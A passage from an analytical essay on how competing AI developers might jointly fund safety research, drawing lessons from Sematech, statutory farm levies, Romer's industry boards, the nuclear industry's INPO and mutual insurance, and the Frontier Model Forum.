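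Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to those of non-members. This is much more than the estimated saving on research, so other causes probably contributed. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors.

### Why the research changed and some members left

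Sematech first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It would build a model chip factory, develop better production methods there and share them with members. But in 1989, an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. Sales that low could have put the suppliers out of business.

Sematech moved money from production methods to contracts with suppliers. By 1991, about 48% of its budget went to outside research, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). The largest effort helped two American companies develop machines that print circuit patterns onto chips. Japanese firms held more than 80% of sales in that market.

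The change made the results harder to keep within the group. Members could share a production method among themselves, but an equipment maker needs customers worldwide to survive. In 1991, Sematech dropped the one-year ban on sales to non-members and left members only the right to order and receive new machines first, which could put them six to nine months ahead, according to Irwin and Klenow. The head of VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, warned that other companies would free ride unless members got some specific advantage.

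The new programme also suited some members less well. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris did the same a year later. They complained that Sematech had shifted from developing better ways of making chips to giving cash to equipment companies. The dues formula set how much each company paid, but not how the money was spent. Unlike the developers in the worked example, two Sematech members with the same revenue could value the same project very differently.

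Smaller chipmakers had mostly stayed out from the start. GAO interviewed executives of 10 non-members, and most said they couldn't afford the minimum dues. They reported slight benefits from Sematech at best, although half thought it was strengthening the American industry at least moderately.

### After the federal money ended

In 1992, GAO asked the 12 remaining members whether they would pay more if the federal contribution fell from $100 million to $80 million a year. Ten said or indicated that they wouldn't. Several explained that the money would have to come from their own research. Two years later, with American chipmakers back in the lead, the board voted to continue without federal funding, according to Sematech's final report to the Defense Department, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*.

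Federal funding ended in 1996, and the members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence that much of the membership found Sematech worth its cost. The refusals of 1992 may have been partly a bargaining position. The companies might still not have started Sematech without federal help. DARPA believed that federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that such rivals could cooperate.

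Without the federal subsidy, Sematech also became less exclusively American. It turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988, but in 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers. By the early 2000s, 5 of its 13 members were foreign. Its dues became secret, so Semiconductor Digest could only estimate them by dividing a budget of about $80 million among 15 companies, for an average of $5.3 million each.

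### What carries over to AI safety research

Sematech shows that competitors can agree on a revenue-based payment and keep to it for years. Some of the work they funded resembles shared safety research, such as standard methods for testing new equipment and a common model for calculating its full cost. At least eight members adopted the cost model, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. Members told GAO that no single company could have imposed such standards. Common tests for dangerous AI capabilities would have a similar advantage over tests that each developer designs for itself.

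Sematech's experience also shows that total spending is a poor measure of a safety fund's success. If three AI developers each spend 10 on nearly the same test, and a fund then builds one good version for 12, they save 18 and may be no less safe. But some duplication is useful, because separate teams may notice different dangers. A fund's supervisors would therefore need to find out which work the developers had stopped doing.

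The 0.5 threshold probably doesn't apply to safety research. It exists because research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model makes the company that pays for it a stronger competitor. Research that only makes a shared catastrophe less likely doesn't take customers from other companies, so the −1 in 2β − 1 disappears and coordination should raise spending at any spillover (β) above zero. But if safety research also improves a developer's products, the competitive effect returns, and developers that coordinate might do less of it.

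Sematech could reward its members with early access to new machines. A safety fund could hardly withhold its methods from non-members, because its members would still be exposed to accidents at other companies. It would also have to admit foreign developers earlier than Sematech admitted foreign chipmakers, or go without their money.

The biggest difference between Sematech and an AI safety fund is that chipmakers could see the benefits in their own factories, as fewer defective chips and lower costs, and they stayed while those savings were worth the dues. AI developers would have no similar way to see that a fund had prevented a catastrophe, so they might leave even if its work was worth far more than it cost.

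## Farm levies that growers set by ballot

LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left Sematech when they disliked how it spent their dues, but farmers can't leave a statutory levy. Everyone who grows or trades the product must pay it by law, and the money usually funds research, advice or marketing for the whole industry. In several countries, growers vote on whether to have a levy, and sometimes on how high it should be. The result also binds those who voted against it.

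Farm research suits funding by levy. A better way to control potato blight, for example, helps every potato grower, but few farms could afford to develop one alone.

### Two levies that British growers ended

British growers of fruit, vegetables, flowers and potatoes used to pay levies to the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body that funds research and advises farmers. In 2020, three Lincolnshire growers campaigned for a ballot on the horticulture levy, and AHDB held one in early 2021. According to FarmingUK's *Growers reject continuation of AHDB's horticulture levy*, the question was "Do you agree that the statutory horticulture levy should continue?" Each business that paid the levy had one vote, whatever its size.

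AHDB (2021) reported a turnout of 69%, with 61% of voters saying no. But large growers tended to vote yes, and when the company that ran the ballot weighted votes by the levy each business paid, 57% were in favour. Fruitnet's *Hort growers vote to scrap AHDB levy* reports that yes voters paid £2.8 million in levy and no voters paid £2 million.

| Annual levy paid by the business | Voted to keep the levy |
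|---|---|
| Up to £5,000 | 36% |
| £5,000 to £10,000 | 38% |
| £10,000 to £20,000 | 46% |
| £20,000 to £50,000 | 71% |
| £50,000 to £100,000 | 57% |
| Over £100,000 | 100% (three businesses) |

Growers of different crops also disagreed. Research on strawberries is of little use to a shrub grower, and 72% of growers of hardy nursery stock, such as garden shrubs, wanted to end the levy, while most growers of tree fruit, soft fruit and mushrooms wanted to keep it.

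The potato industry voted a few weeks later, after 176 businesses had asked for a ballot. Cunningham's *Majority vote against continuation of potato levy* reports that turnout was 64% and that 66.4% voted to end the levy. Weighting the votes by levy paid gave almost the same result, with 63.2% against. Companies that bought potatoes also paid a levy, and 82.1% of them voted against the levy.

The horticulture result started a dispute about how to count votes. AHDB's chair, Nicholas Saphir, called the picture "very complex" and pointed to the differences between large and small businesses. Simon Redden, one of the campaigners, accused Saphir of trying to change the rules after the vote. John Bratley, another campaigner, warned in HortiDaily's *UK horticulture decisively rejects AHDB in petition* that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the votes of three quarters of potato levy payers.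 The law gave each business one vote but left the final decision to ministers, so both sides still had a reason to argue about how to interpret the result.

Ministers accepted both results. In May 2022, members of Parliament debated the order that abolished the levies. Hansard's *Draft Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) records that they expected AHDB to lose about £13 million of its £57 million annual income. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, had taken over the monitoring of potato blight and aphids as a stopgap. AHDB would keep helping horticulture growers obtain emergency approval for pesticides until 2023, while the industry looked for another way to pay for that work. The fruit and mushroom growers who had voted for the levy lost it too, although they could still set up a voluntary one.

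Taxpayers seem to have filled part of the gap, although a minister had told the House of Lords that public money should not replace levy-funded work. In a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*), the government said that it had helped the industry set up a new crop protection body and had committed over £104 million through a farming innovation programme. Lord Redesdale, who chaired a Lords committee on horticulture in 2023, complained in The Grocer that many research organisations had to keep applying for grants, and said this was no long-term solution.

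During the debate, the opposition spokesman, Daniel Zeichner, said the defeats happened because AHDB had listened too little to growers and changed too slowly, and because many growers had such thin profits that they wanted to save the money. The second reason is also a concern for a safety fund. A company in financial trouble may vote against a levy it knows is worthwhile, because it has to pay now and the benefits come later.

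### Ranking the rates in Australia

Australian wool growers pay a percentage of their wool income to Australian Wool Innovation, a company that funds research and marketing, and they vote on the percentage every three years. Under the rules in the company's *WoolPoll 2024* (2024), they can rank up to five rates. If no rate has a majority of first choices, the votes for the least popular rates go to those growers' next choices.

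Growers who sell more wool get more votes. To take part, a grower needs to have paid only $100 in levies over three years, according to *Wool growers vote to set the levy rate* (2024). At a rate of 1.5%, that takes wool sales of about $2,200 a year.

In 2024 the choices were 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The existing rate was 1.5%, and the company's board wanted 2% (Sim, *Australian growers' WoolPoll vote maintains levy at 1.5pc*, 2024). The 2% rate initially led with 37.85% of the votes, just ahead of 1.5% with 37.35%. The other 24.8% went to 1% or no levy. Most of the next choices on those ballots favoured 1.5%, which won with 56% (Australian Wool Innovation, *2024 WoolPoll result*, 2024).

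If the rate with the most first choices had won, the levy would have risen by a third, against the wishes of most voters. The count of preferences instead produced 1.5%, the rate favored by the median vote. A majority vote among the three unequal developers in the worked example also produced the fund that the middle developer wanted.

Wool growers disagreed widely in WoolPoll even though they all pay the same percentage of their sales. In the worked example, a levy of that kind made all three developers want the same fund. Some growers may expect the research to help them less than it helps others, and some may distrust the company that spends the money. AI developers could differ in the same ways, so a levy proportional to revenue would probably narrow their disagreements without ending them.

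Australian Wool Innovation announced spending cuts of about $13 million even though the levy rate stayed the same. It based the figure on its forecasts, presumably of lower income from wool sales. Voting on a percentage therefore doesn't fix the budget, so research programmes that take many years need reserves for years when income falls.

Still, the Australian levy continued despite a disagreement that might have ended it under the British rules. British growers could vote only for the full levy or none, and nobody knows how many of those who voted no would have accepted a smaller one. A ranked ballot lets such growers vote for a smaller levy instead of voting to end it.

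### The same votes under other rules

Since the New Zealand Parliament's *Commodity Levies Amendment Act 1993*, an industry body has had to hold a referendum before the government can order a levy. MSC NewsWire's *Horticulture levy votes successful* explains that growers must renew a horticulture levy every six years, and that officials count each vote twice, once per grower and once weighted by value. A levy needs a majority by both counts.

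Popular levies pass this double test easily. In the 2023 kiwifruit referendum, 91% of the growers who voted supported the levy, and they grew 94% of the voters' fruit, according to Scoop's *Kiwifruit Growers Show Outstanding Support For Advocacy Group*. Scoop's *Sheepmeat and beef levies to continue* reports that farmers backed those levies by both counts in a vote held before the old levies expired in April 2010.

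Weighting votes by producer size doesn't reliably help a levy pass, because large producers aren't always keener on a levy than small ones. When New Zealand's wool growers voted on a new levy in 2014, a preliminary count showed that 56.8% of voters opposed it, rising to 59.7% when votes were weighted by size (Rural News Group, 2014).

The United States sets a higher threshold for approving marketing orders, which can make all growers of a crop pay for research and advertising. According to the economist Paul Romer's *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993), an order typically needs the support of two thirds of the growers, or of growers who produce two thirds of the output. The table applies these rules to the British votes, using levy paid as a proxy for output.

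| Rule | Horticulture levy | Potato levy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of businesses (used in Britain) | Ends | Ends |
| Simple majority by levy paid | Continues | Ends |
| Majority by both counts needed to keep it | Ends | Ends |
| Two thirds by either count needed to keep it | Ends | Ends |
| Two thirds of businesses needed to end it | Continues | Continues |

With 1,196 votes cast, the potato levy would have survived under the last rule by about four votes. A two-thirds requirement can thus save or sink the same levy, depending on whether its supporters or its opponents have to reach it. (Some growers might have voted differently, or not at all, under another rule.)

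The Australian votes are just as sensitive. Suppose every increase in the wool levy needed a two-thirds majority, and growers preferred the available rate closest to their first choice. The levy would then stop at 1.5%, because 75.2% of the votes were for at least that much but only 37.85% for more. If every increase needed unanimous consent, a single grower who wanted no levy could keep it at zero.

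In the worked example, the largest developer could set the fund's size alone if votes were weighted by revenue, and two small developers could keep it small if every developer had one vote. Under the New Zealand test, neither side could impose a levy alone, but either could block one.

### The case against forced payment

Some growers object to being forced to pay at all. A levy can make a business fund research that it doesn't want or that helps a competitor more. The British campaigners also resented having to pay after winning the vote. Farmers Weekly's *Potato growers vote overwhelmingly to scrap AHDB levy* reported that AHDB would keep collecting the levy for 2021/22 while ministers decided what to do. The Press and Journal's *Horticulture growers demand immediate end to AHDB levy* reported that the campaigners called for an immediate end to the horticulture levy, which had raised about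 £7 million the year before.

Such objections are hard to answer with figures on value for money. Romer cites an estimate by the economist Zvi Griliches that public research on hybrid corn gave society a return of about 40%, and says that later studies of many kinds of research found returns of 30% to 50%. But taxpayers paid for the corn research, and society's return includes the benefit to people who buy food, so the estimate doesn't show what growers get back from a levy. Romer adds that economists can't measure returns in any single industry precisely enough to decide where research money should go.

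Growers can even lose from successful research. In a comment published with Romer's paper, Griliches points out that people don't buy much more food when it gets cheaper. If a new variety raised every farm's potato harvest by 10% and the price fell by 20%, growers' revenue would fall by 12%. Growers who foresaw this might vote against research that would benefit the country. Safety research doesn't push down prices in this way, so AI developers would have less reason to fear its success. In both industries, though, much of the benefit goes to people who can't vote on the levy.

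Critics also argue about which producers benefit. The British results by size suggest that large growers valued AHDB's work more than small ones did. Redden disagreed and said many large vegetable growers wanted to leave because they could do their own research and keep the results to themselves. Zeichner worried about the small growers, who had mostly voted no. Large businesses could still buy services from AHDB, but without the levy they would no longer help pay for research that small ones could use. Both views could be right if small growers needed the research but could not afford it.

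Low turnout weakens the claim that a levy has the industry's consent. WoolProducers, a growers' organisation, complained that only around 20% of eligible growers vote in WoolPoll. Turnout is higher when weighted by the number of votes each grower holds. In 2015, 31.83% of growers took part and cast 50.68% of the possible votes, according to the Crookwell Gazette's *WoolPoll will go to a preference count*. On average, growers who voted had about 2.2 times as many votes as those who didn't. Low turnout would be less of a concern with only a few AI developers, because each could see that its vote might decide the result.

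### What happens when a vote binds only some

One response to these objections would be to let unwilling producers opt out, but an experiment suggests that this could remove most of the benefit. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, which played one after another. Each group received a pool of 100 units worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

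The researchers started 20 pools under each of three rules. The table shows the share of groups that passed on a full pool. Groups that inherited an empty pool count as failures.

| Rule | Groups that passed on a full pool |
|---|---|
| Each member decides alone | 6% |
| All five vote, and each takes the median amount | 100% |
| Three vote and take their median amount, and two decide alone | 32% |

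Without voting, 68% of the players took no more than their fair share of 10, but no pool lasted until the fourth group. If three members take 10 each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70 and the pool is gone. If all five vote for those same amounts instead, the median is 10, so each member takes 10 and the group takes 50.

Voting also made people more cooperative, and 88% voted to take 10 or less. They no longer had to fear that others would take more while they held back.

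When the vote bound only three members, the other two could undo its effect. The three took 10 units each, which left 20 for the other two. In one case, one of the unbound members took 20 and the other took 5, so the total was 55 and the pool was lost.

Full voting still worked fairly well when groups had to give up more. When the limit was 30 units per group, or 6 per member, 71% of groups left a full pool for the next group.

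These players had no selfish reason to vote for restraint, because only later groups gained from it. The developers in the worked example do have a selfish reason, because the fund protects their own stakes. In that respect, the experiment was a harder test of voting than a safety fund would be.

But the players could earn a bonus of at most $1, and they were private individuals who may have enjoyed being generous. Companies that answer to shareholders may be less willing to give up money for outsiders. Hauser and colleagues also excluded about half of the people they recruited, because they failed questions about the rules. The players all had equal claims on the pool, so the experiment didn't test the conflicts over size and product that divided the British growers. It is stronger evidence for binding everyone than for the hope that companies would vote for a large enough fund.

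### Romer's boards: compulsory payment with a choice of recipient

Romer proposed keeping the compulsory levy but giving each company more control over its own money. He modelled the plan on marketing orders and intended it for any American industry that lacked shared research or training.

Companies would first petition the secretary of commerce, who would hold a public hearing on whether their plan met a genuine public need. This review was meant to stop companies from using a levy for private ends. At the time, about half of all farm marketing orders restricted output, which raises prices, and Romer wanted the law to rule out such restrictions.

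All companies in the industry would then vote on the levy, which might be 1% of sales, with a cap of about 2%. The law could have votes counted by sales, by number of companies or by both. If enough companies voted yes, all of them would have to pay, so none could free ride by refusing.

Next, each company would choose which board received its money. A company with sales of $200 million would owe $2 million, and could give it all to a board that funded university research or split it between that board and another that developed better machinery. Any company could start a new board. Romer hoped that competition among boards would prevent the waste and complacency that can set in when one organisation has a guaranteed income. Because companies would choose the boards, members of Congress would also find it harder to steer research money to their own districts.

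The boards could pay only for work open to the whole industry. They couldn't fund research inside a member company, lobby politicians or pay money back to members. These limits would make it hard for a majority to vote itself grants at the others' expense. Foreign companies would vote and pay on the same terms as American ones, so the plan would do little harm if other countries copied it. If no board did work worth its cost, companies could abolish the levy at a regular vote.

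A choice of boards might have eased the dispute between British fruit growers and shrub growers, because the two groups could have paid for different research. It wouldn't have satisfied growers who didn't want to pay a levy at all.

Griliches saw that free riding could return when companies chose which board to fund. A small company might choose a board that suited its own tastes and leave the important research to larger companies. For example, an AI developer that had to pay $10 million either way could fund a board that trained engineers it hoped to hire, and rely on its rivals to fund tests for dangerous capabilities. If every developer did this, the levy would raise its full amount but pay for very little safety research. Allowing only safety boards would reduce the problem, although each developer could still favour work that was most useful for its own products.

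Other economists who discussed the plan disagreed about whether compulsion was necessary. Linda Cohen thought it might be the only way to keep joint research going in competitive industries. The utility Southern California Edison had left the voluntary Electric Power Research Institute because it no longer wanted to share technology once its industry became more competitive. Timothy Bresnahan doubted that companies wanted more joint research at all, since few had set up joint ventures after antitrust law began to allow them. Romer himself cited a voluntary counterexample, CableLabs, which collected 2 cents a month per subscriber from cable companies that served 85% of American subscribers. But those companies mostly operated in separate areas, while AI developers compete for the same customers.

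Michael Katz warned that the government would have to decide which companies belonged to an industry. For AI, that would mean deciding whether to charge only companies that train the most capable models, or also those that adapt and sell other companies' models. Some companies could avoid the levy by changing how they did business if the definition were too narrow, while too broad a definition could let thousands of small firms with little influence over catastrophic risk outvote the developers that create most of it.

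Romer thought the biggest danger was that established companies would use a levy to protect themselves from new ones. The steelworkers' union had proposed a charge of $5 on every ton of steel to cover pension and health costs at large, old steel companies. That would have made newer mills subsidise their competitors. Under Romer's rules, the newer mills could have sent their payments to a board of their own. The same rules would protect AI start-ups, and a levy on sales would cost them little until they had customers.

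## The nuclear operators' common safety institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, write common standards, train staff and share lessons from mishaps. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. Unlike the British growers, they have no legal duty to pay, but an operator that left would struggle to get the insurance it needs to stay open.

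### Dues, directors and inspections

INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues, according to its own account of January 2025, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published. That is about $1.2 million for each of the 94 operating reactors. Each company's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. Members also lend staff for 18 to 24 months, and these make up about a third of INPO's technical workforce. INPO expected about 650 more people to join short visits in 2025.

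INPO's board approves the dues that member companies pay, and it consists of INPO's own chief executive and chief executives from those companies. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the members elect the board every year. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board.

Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The larger visits involve 18 to 25 experts, some from other operators. They examine maintenance and training, watch the plant's staff deal with simulated emergencies, and rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a much reduced margin of safety). As of 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

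INPO tells the company's chief executive the rating in private because it believes staff would speak less openly to inspectors if outsiders could read the reports. A plant with a poor rating gets closer monitoring and a recovery plan, with help from experts at other companies. If the plant's managers don't respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done as of 2007.

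The political scientist Joseph Rees found that INPO relied mainly on peer pressure. His 1990s book, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named after the operators' belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives and showed them every company's rating by name. Executives whose plants had done badly then had to face the people whose businesses those plants endangered.

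Peer pressure was sometimes not enough without government action. In 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already pressed the owner to improve, without much success. Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

Operators who depend on one another's reputation may also want to hide problems. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors. When the case began to reveal failings on both sides, other operators pressed them to settle, which spared the industry more bad publicity. INPO's secrecy carries a similar risk, because the public can't check whether its ratings are too generous.

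### Insurance that keeps members in

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its own site. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site, and only one insurer provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders.

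Trout explains that NEIL sells policies only to members of INPO. A company that stopped paying INPO's dues could therefore lose its insurance and, unless it found another form of cover the NRC accepted, the right to run its reactors. This solves the problem that the three developers in the worked example could not overcome, which was that each could gain by leaving the fund while the others kept paying.

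NEIL also reads INPO's inspection reports and uses the results in deciding what each member pays for insurance, so a poor rating can cost a member money. Good results for the whole group can bring money back. Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, estimates its share of NEIL's payout to members for 2025 at $114 million in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its *Form 10-K* for that year. But if claims were unusually high, NEIL could demand up to $297 million a year from Constellation on top of its normal premiums. NEIL has never made such a demand of its members.

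### One operator's bill for another's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which deals with harm to the public, limits how much nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Since a 1975 amendment, it has also made them share the cost of a large one. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators divide the rest equally among 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With the surcharge, the total available is about $16.3 billion.

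The operators pay these shares only after an accident. The text of the law on OpenJurist describes them as insurance premiums deferred until the public has suffered damage. The law also limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor in any year, to protect companies from a sudden bill.

Suppose an accident at another company's plant caused $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, or $47.4 million per reactor. Constellation owns the equivalent of about 21 reactors, so it would owe about $1 billion, even if its own plants were perfectly safe. The table shows what it would owe for accidents of different sizes.

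| Damage to the public | Bill per reactor | Constellation's bill | Years to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million or less | Nothing | Nothing | – |
| $2 billion | $15.8 million | About $330 million | 1 |
| $5 billion | $47.4 million | About $1 billion | 2 |
| $16.3 billion or more | $165.9 million | About $3.5 billion | 7 |

Sharing the bill gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, but it also weakens their incentive to run their own plants safely. In the $5 billion example, the company that caused the accident would pay the same $47.4 million per reactor as everyone else. If it had only one reactor, the others would pay almost 99% of the shared bill. It would still lose its plant, but the liability rule itself does little to punish carelessness, which is partly why inspections and safety-based premiums are useful.

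No American accident has yet triggered the shared payments. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the $140 million of ordinary insurance then available. A bigger accident could easily exceed all the cover. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy. It also gives operators less reason than society has to prevent the worst accidents.

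Operators probably have more to fear from closures than from the shared bill. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A large, 1,000-megawatt American reactor might sell about 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, a year's closure would cost it about $330 million in sales, twice the maximum Price-Anderson bill. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, warns companies new to the industry that a serious event at any plant would cause problems for all of them.

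Even so, operators didn't act on a shared danger until an accident made it vivid. They had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, and Trout points out that they formed INPO only after Three Mile Island. Trout says the same of NEIL, but Constellation says NEIL was formed in 1973. If so, operators were already insuring one another's property six years before the accident. They still had no body that inspected plants and could make a bad result expensive.

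### Did the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported that the median plant produced more than 91%, and that most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

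In its account of 2025, INPO describes performance at or near record levels, but also some setbacks. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO set out to halve the number of serious equipment and staff failures from its 2021 level by 2030, and says this is proving difficult.

These figures measure reliability and routine safety more than the risk of a catastrophe. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had kept running while the hole grew, even though INPO and the NRC both visited regularly. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture and made every other plant study the case.

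It's hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Irwin and Klenow could at least compare Sematech's members with companies that had stayed out, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, staff gained decades of experience with the same machines, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average.

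Changes of ownership mattered too. Starting in the late 1990s, independent power companies bought almost half of America's reactors. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the merging of plants into larger fleets were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. INPO inspected plants under both old and new owners, so membership can't explain that difference. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety suffered after the sales, and some measures improved.

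INPO probably helped in part by checking how plants used joint research. In the 1980s, leaking steam generator tubes often forced plants to stop. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund jointly, developed guidance on finding and repairing damaged tubes, but plants applied it unevenly, and in 1995 the industry asked INPO to check them. By 2007, INPO's inspectors rarely found a serious problem with steam generators, partly because some companies had replaced theirs. Joint research is worth little if plants don't use it properly, and the same applies to a safety test that an AI developer can run badly or only after releasing a model.

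Gains in reliability also made INPO easy to pay for. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, a rise from 63% to 91% of full output is worth about $98 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. If INPO had caused 2% of that gain, the added revenue would exceed its current cost per reactor. Like Sematech's members, nuclear operators could see part of the return in their own accounts.

### Where AI developers differ

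When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate regions and hardly competed. A company could teach another how to prevent a leak without losing customers. State regulators also set electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs, so customers rather than shareholders usually paid for safety work. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no regulator sets their prices to cover contributions to a common fund.

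Competition alone might not rule out an AI version of INPO. INPO survived when several states opened their electricity markets, and its rules forbid members from using what they learn from it to gain an advantage over one another. But electricity is the same product whoever generates it, and most operators buy their reactors from outside suppliers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model could reveal the methods that make its product better. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but they might know less about the newest systems.

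The operators also faced a government regulator, the NRC, which can take away a plant's licence. Trout cites Gunningham and Rees's argument that industries regulate themselves well only while they fear stricter regulation. If the NRC did not require operators to buy insurance, NEIL would have much less power to keep them in INPO. The United States has no similar licence for the most capable AI models, although there are proposals to supervise their developers.

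Cooperation with foreign companies could be easier to arrange than it looks. INPO runs the Atlanta branch of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include two Chinese power companies as well as all the American ones. Members inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps. But in recent years US export controls have reduced how much INPO can share, and they would probably limit an international AI body much more.

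Nuclear inspectors know a good deal about what makes a reactor dangerous. They can check whether a valve works or whether a crew follows the right steps in an emergency. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model as reliably, so an INPO for AI would have to pay for research on inspection before its ratings could be very informative.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout proposes that the US government require the few frontier AI companies to carry insurance against specified catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. This could lead them to set up their own mutual insurer, which would inspect its members, set conditions for cover and fund common safety research.

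Trout intends the requirement to overcome free riding on safety research. If all the leading developers belonged to the same mutual, they would pay for its research together and share the savings from fewer claims. Members would also elect the mutual's board, which Trout sees as the nearest practical equivalent to letting competitors vote on one another's behaviour. With the government's approval, the mutual could also protect its members from antitrust action over joint safety work.

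A mutual might spend more on safety research than its members would separately. Suppose, for example, that five developers each have $2 billion of cover, and that a research project would lower each one's chance of a full claim by one percentage point a year. A developer that paid for its own losses would save an expected $20 million a year. The mutual would save $100 million, so it could justify spending five times as much. But it would count only the losses it insured, unless its members voted to spend more on research to protect their own future profits. If one catastrophe caused $200 billion of damage, the mutual would pay 1% of it.

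Trout expects a mutual to support research that makes its members' current products safer, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems. The mutual would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because those wouldn't reduce claims on existing products. Governments would still need to pay for that work.

The proposal depends on several conditions:

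- The law must name the catastrophes, because insurers would otherwise exclude them from the policies.
- Developers must not use insurance companies that they own alone. Google and Microsoft could easily insure themselves this way, and they would then have no reason to join the others.
- The insurer needs a high rating for financial strength, so that it can resist pressure to charge too little.
- Courts should hold developers strictly liable, which means they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. If developers were liable only for falling below the industry's usual standards, a single insurer could save money by keeping those standards low.

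Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide this much cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that even a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of that amount each year, and that cover much above $500 million might not be available. To stop developers from using this as an excuse, the government could threaten to make insurers offer cover jointly. Developers would then pay higher premiums than in a mutual, which returns its surplus to members.

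Price is also a serious difficulty for a mutual. At 6% to 10%, five developers with $2 billion of cover each would together pay $600 million to $1 billion a year in premiums, and a single full claim would use up two to three years of those premiums. NEIL spreads its risks over dozens of plants with long operating records. An AI mutual would have only a few members, and the same flaw might appear in several of their models at once. The mutual would probably need other insurers or the government to cover part of the loss.

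Critics also doubt that anyone can work out how risky each developer is. Trout accepts that insurance prices would be crude at first, perhaps based on how widely a company's systems are used. But an insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take certain precautions. Even crude prices would make companies pay now for dangers they might otherwise ignore, although they would do less to reward the most careful companies than accurate prices would.

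A private body could also take over work that the government should learn to do itself. In the nuclear industry, INPO and the NRC both inspect plants, and INPO makes sure that the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules it finds. Without a regulator like the NRC, the few competitors in an AI mutual would be left to judge one another, and they could all save money by agreeing to be lenient.

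## The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent to INPO among AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members write common guidance, warn one another about threats and, together with outside donors, have paid for some independent safety research. Unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't inspect its members. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), while INPO has about $110 million a year to spend.

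### What members pay and how they vote

A company can join the Frontier Model Forum only if it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires members to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish their guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. Members must also support independent research, take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

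These conditions make membership a sign of good practice. They also exclude developers that take little interest in safety, whose accidents can still harm the members.

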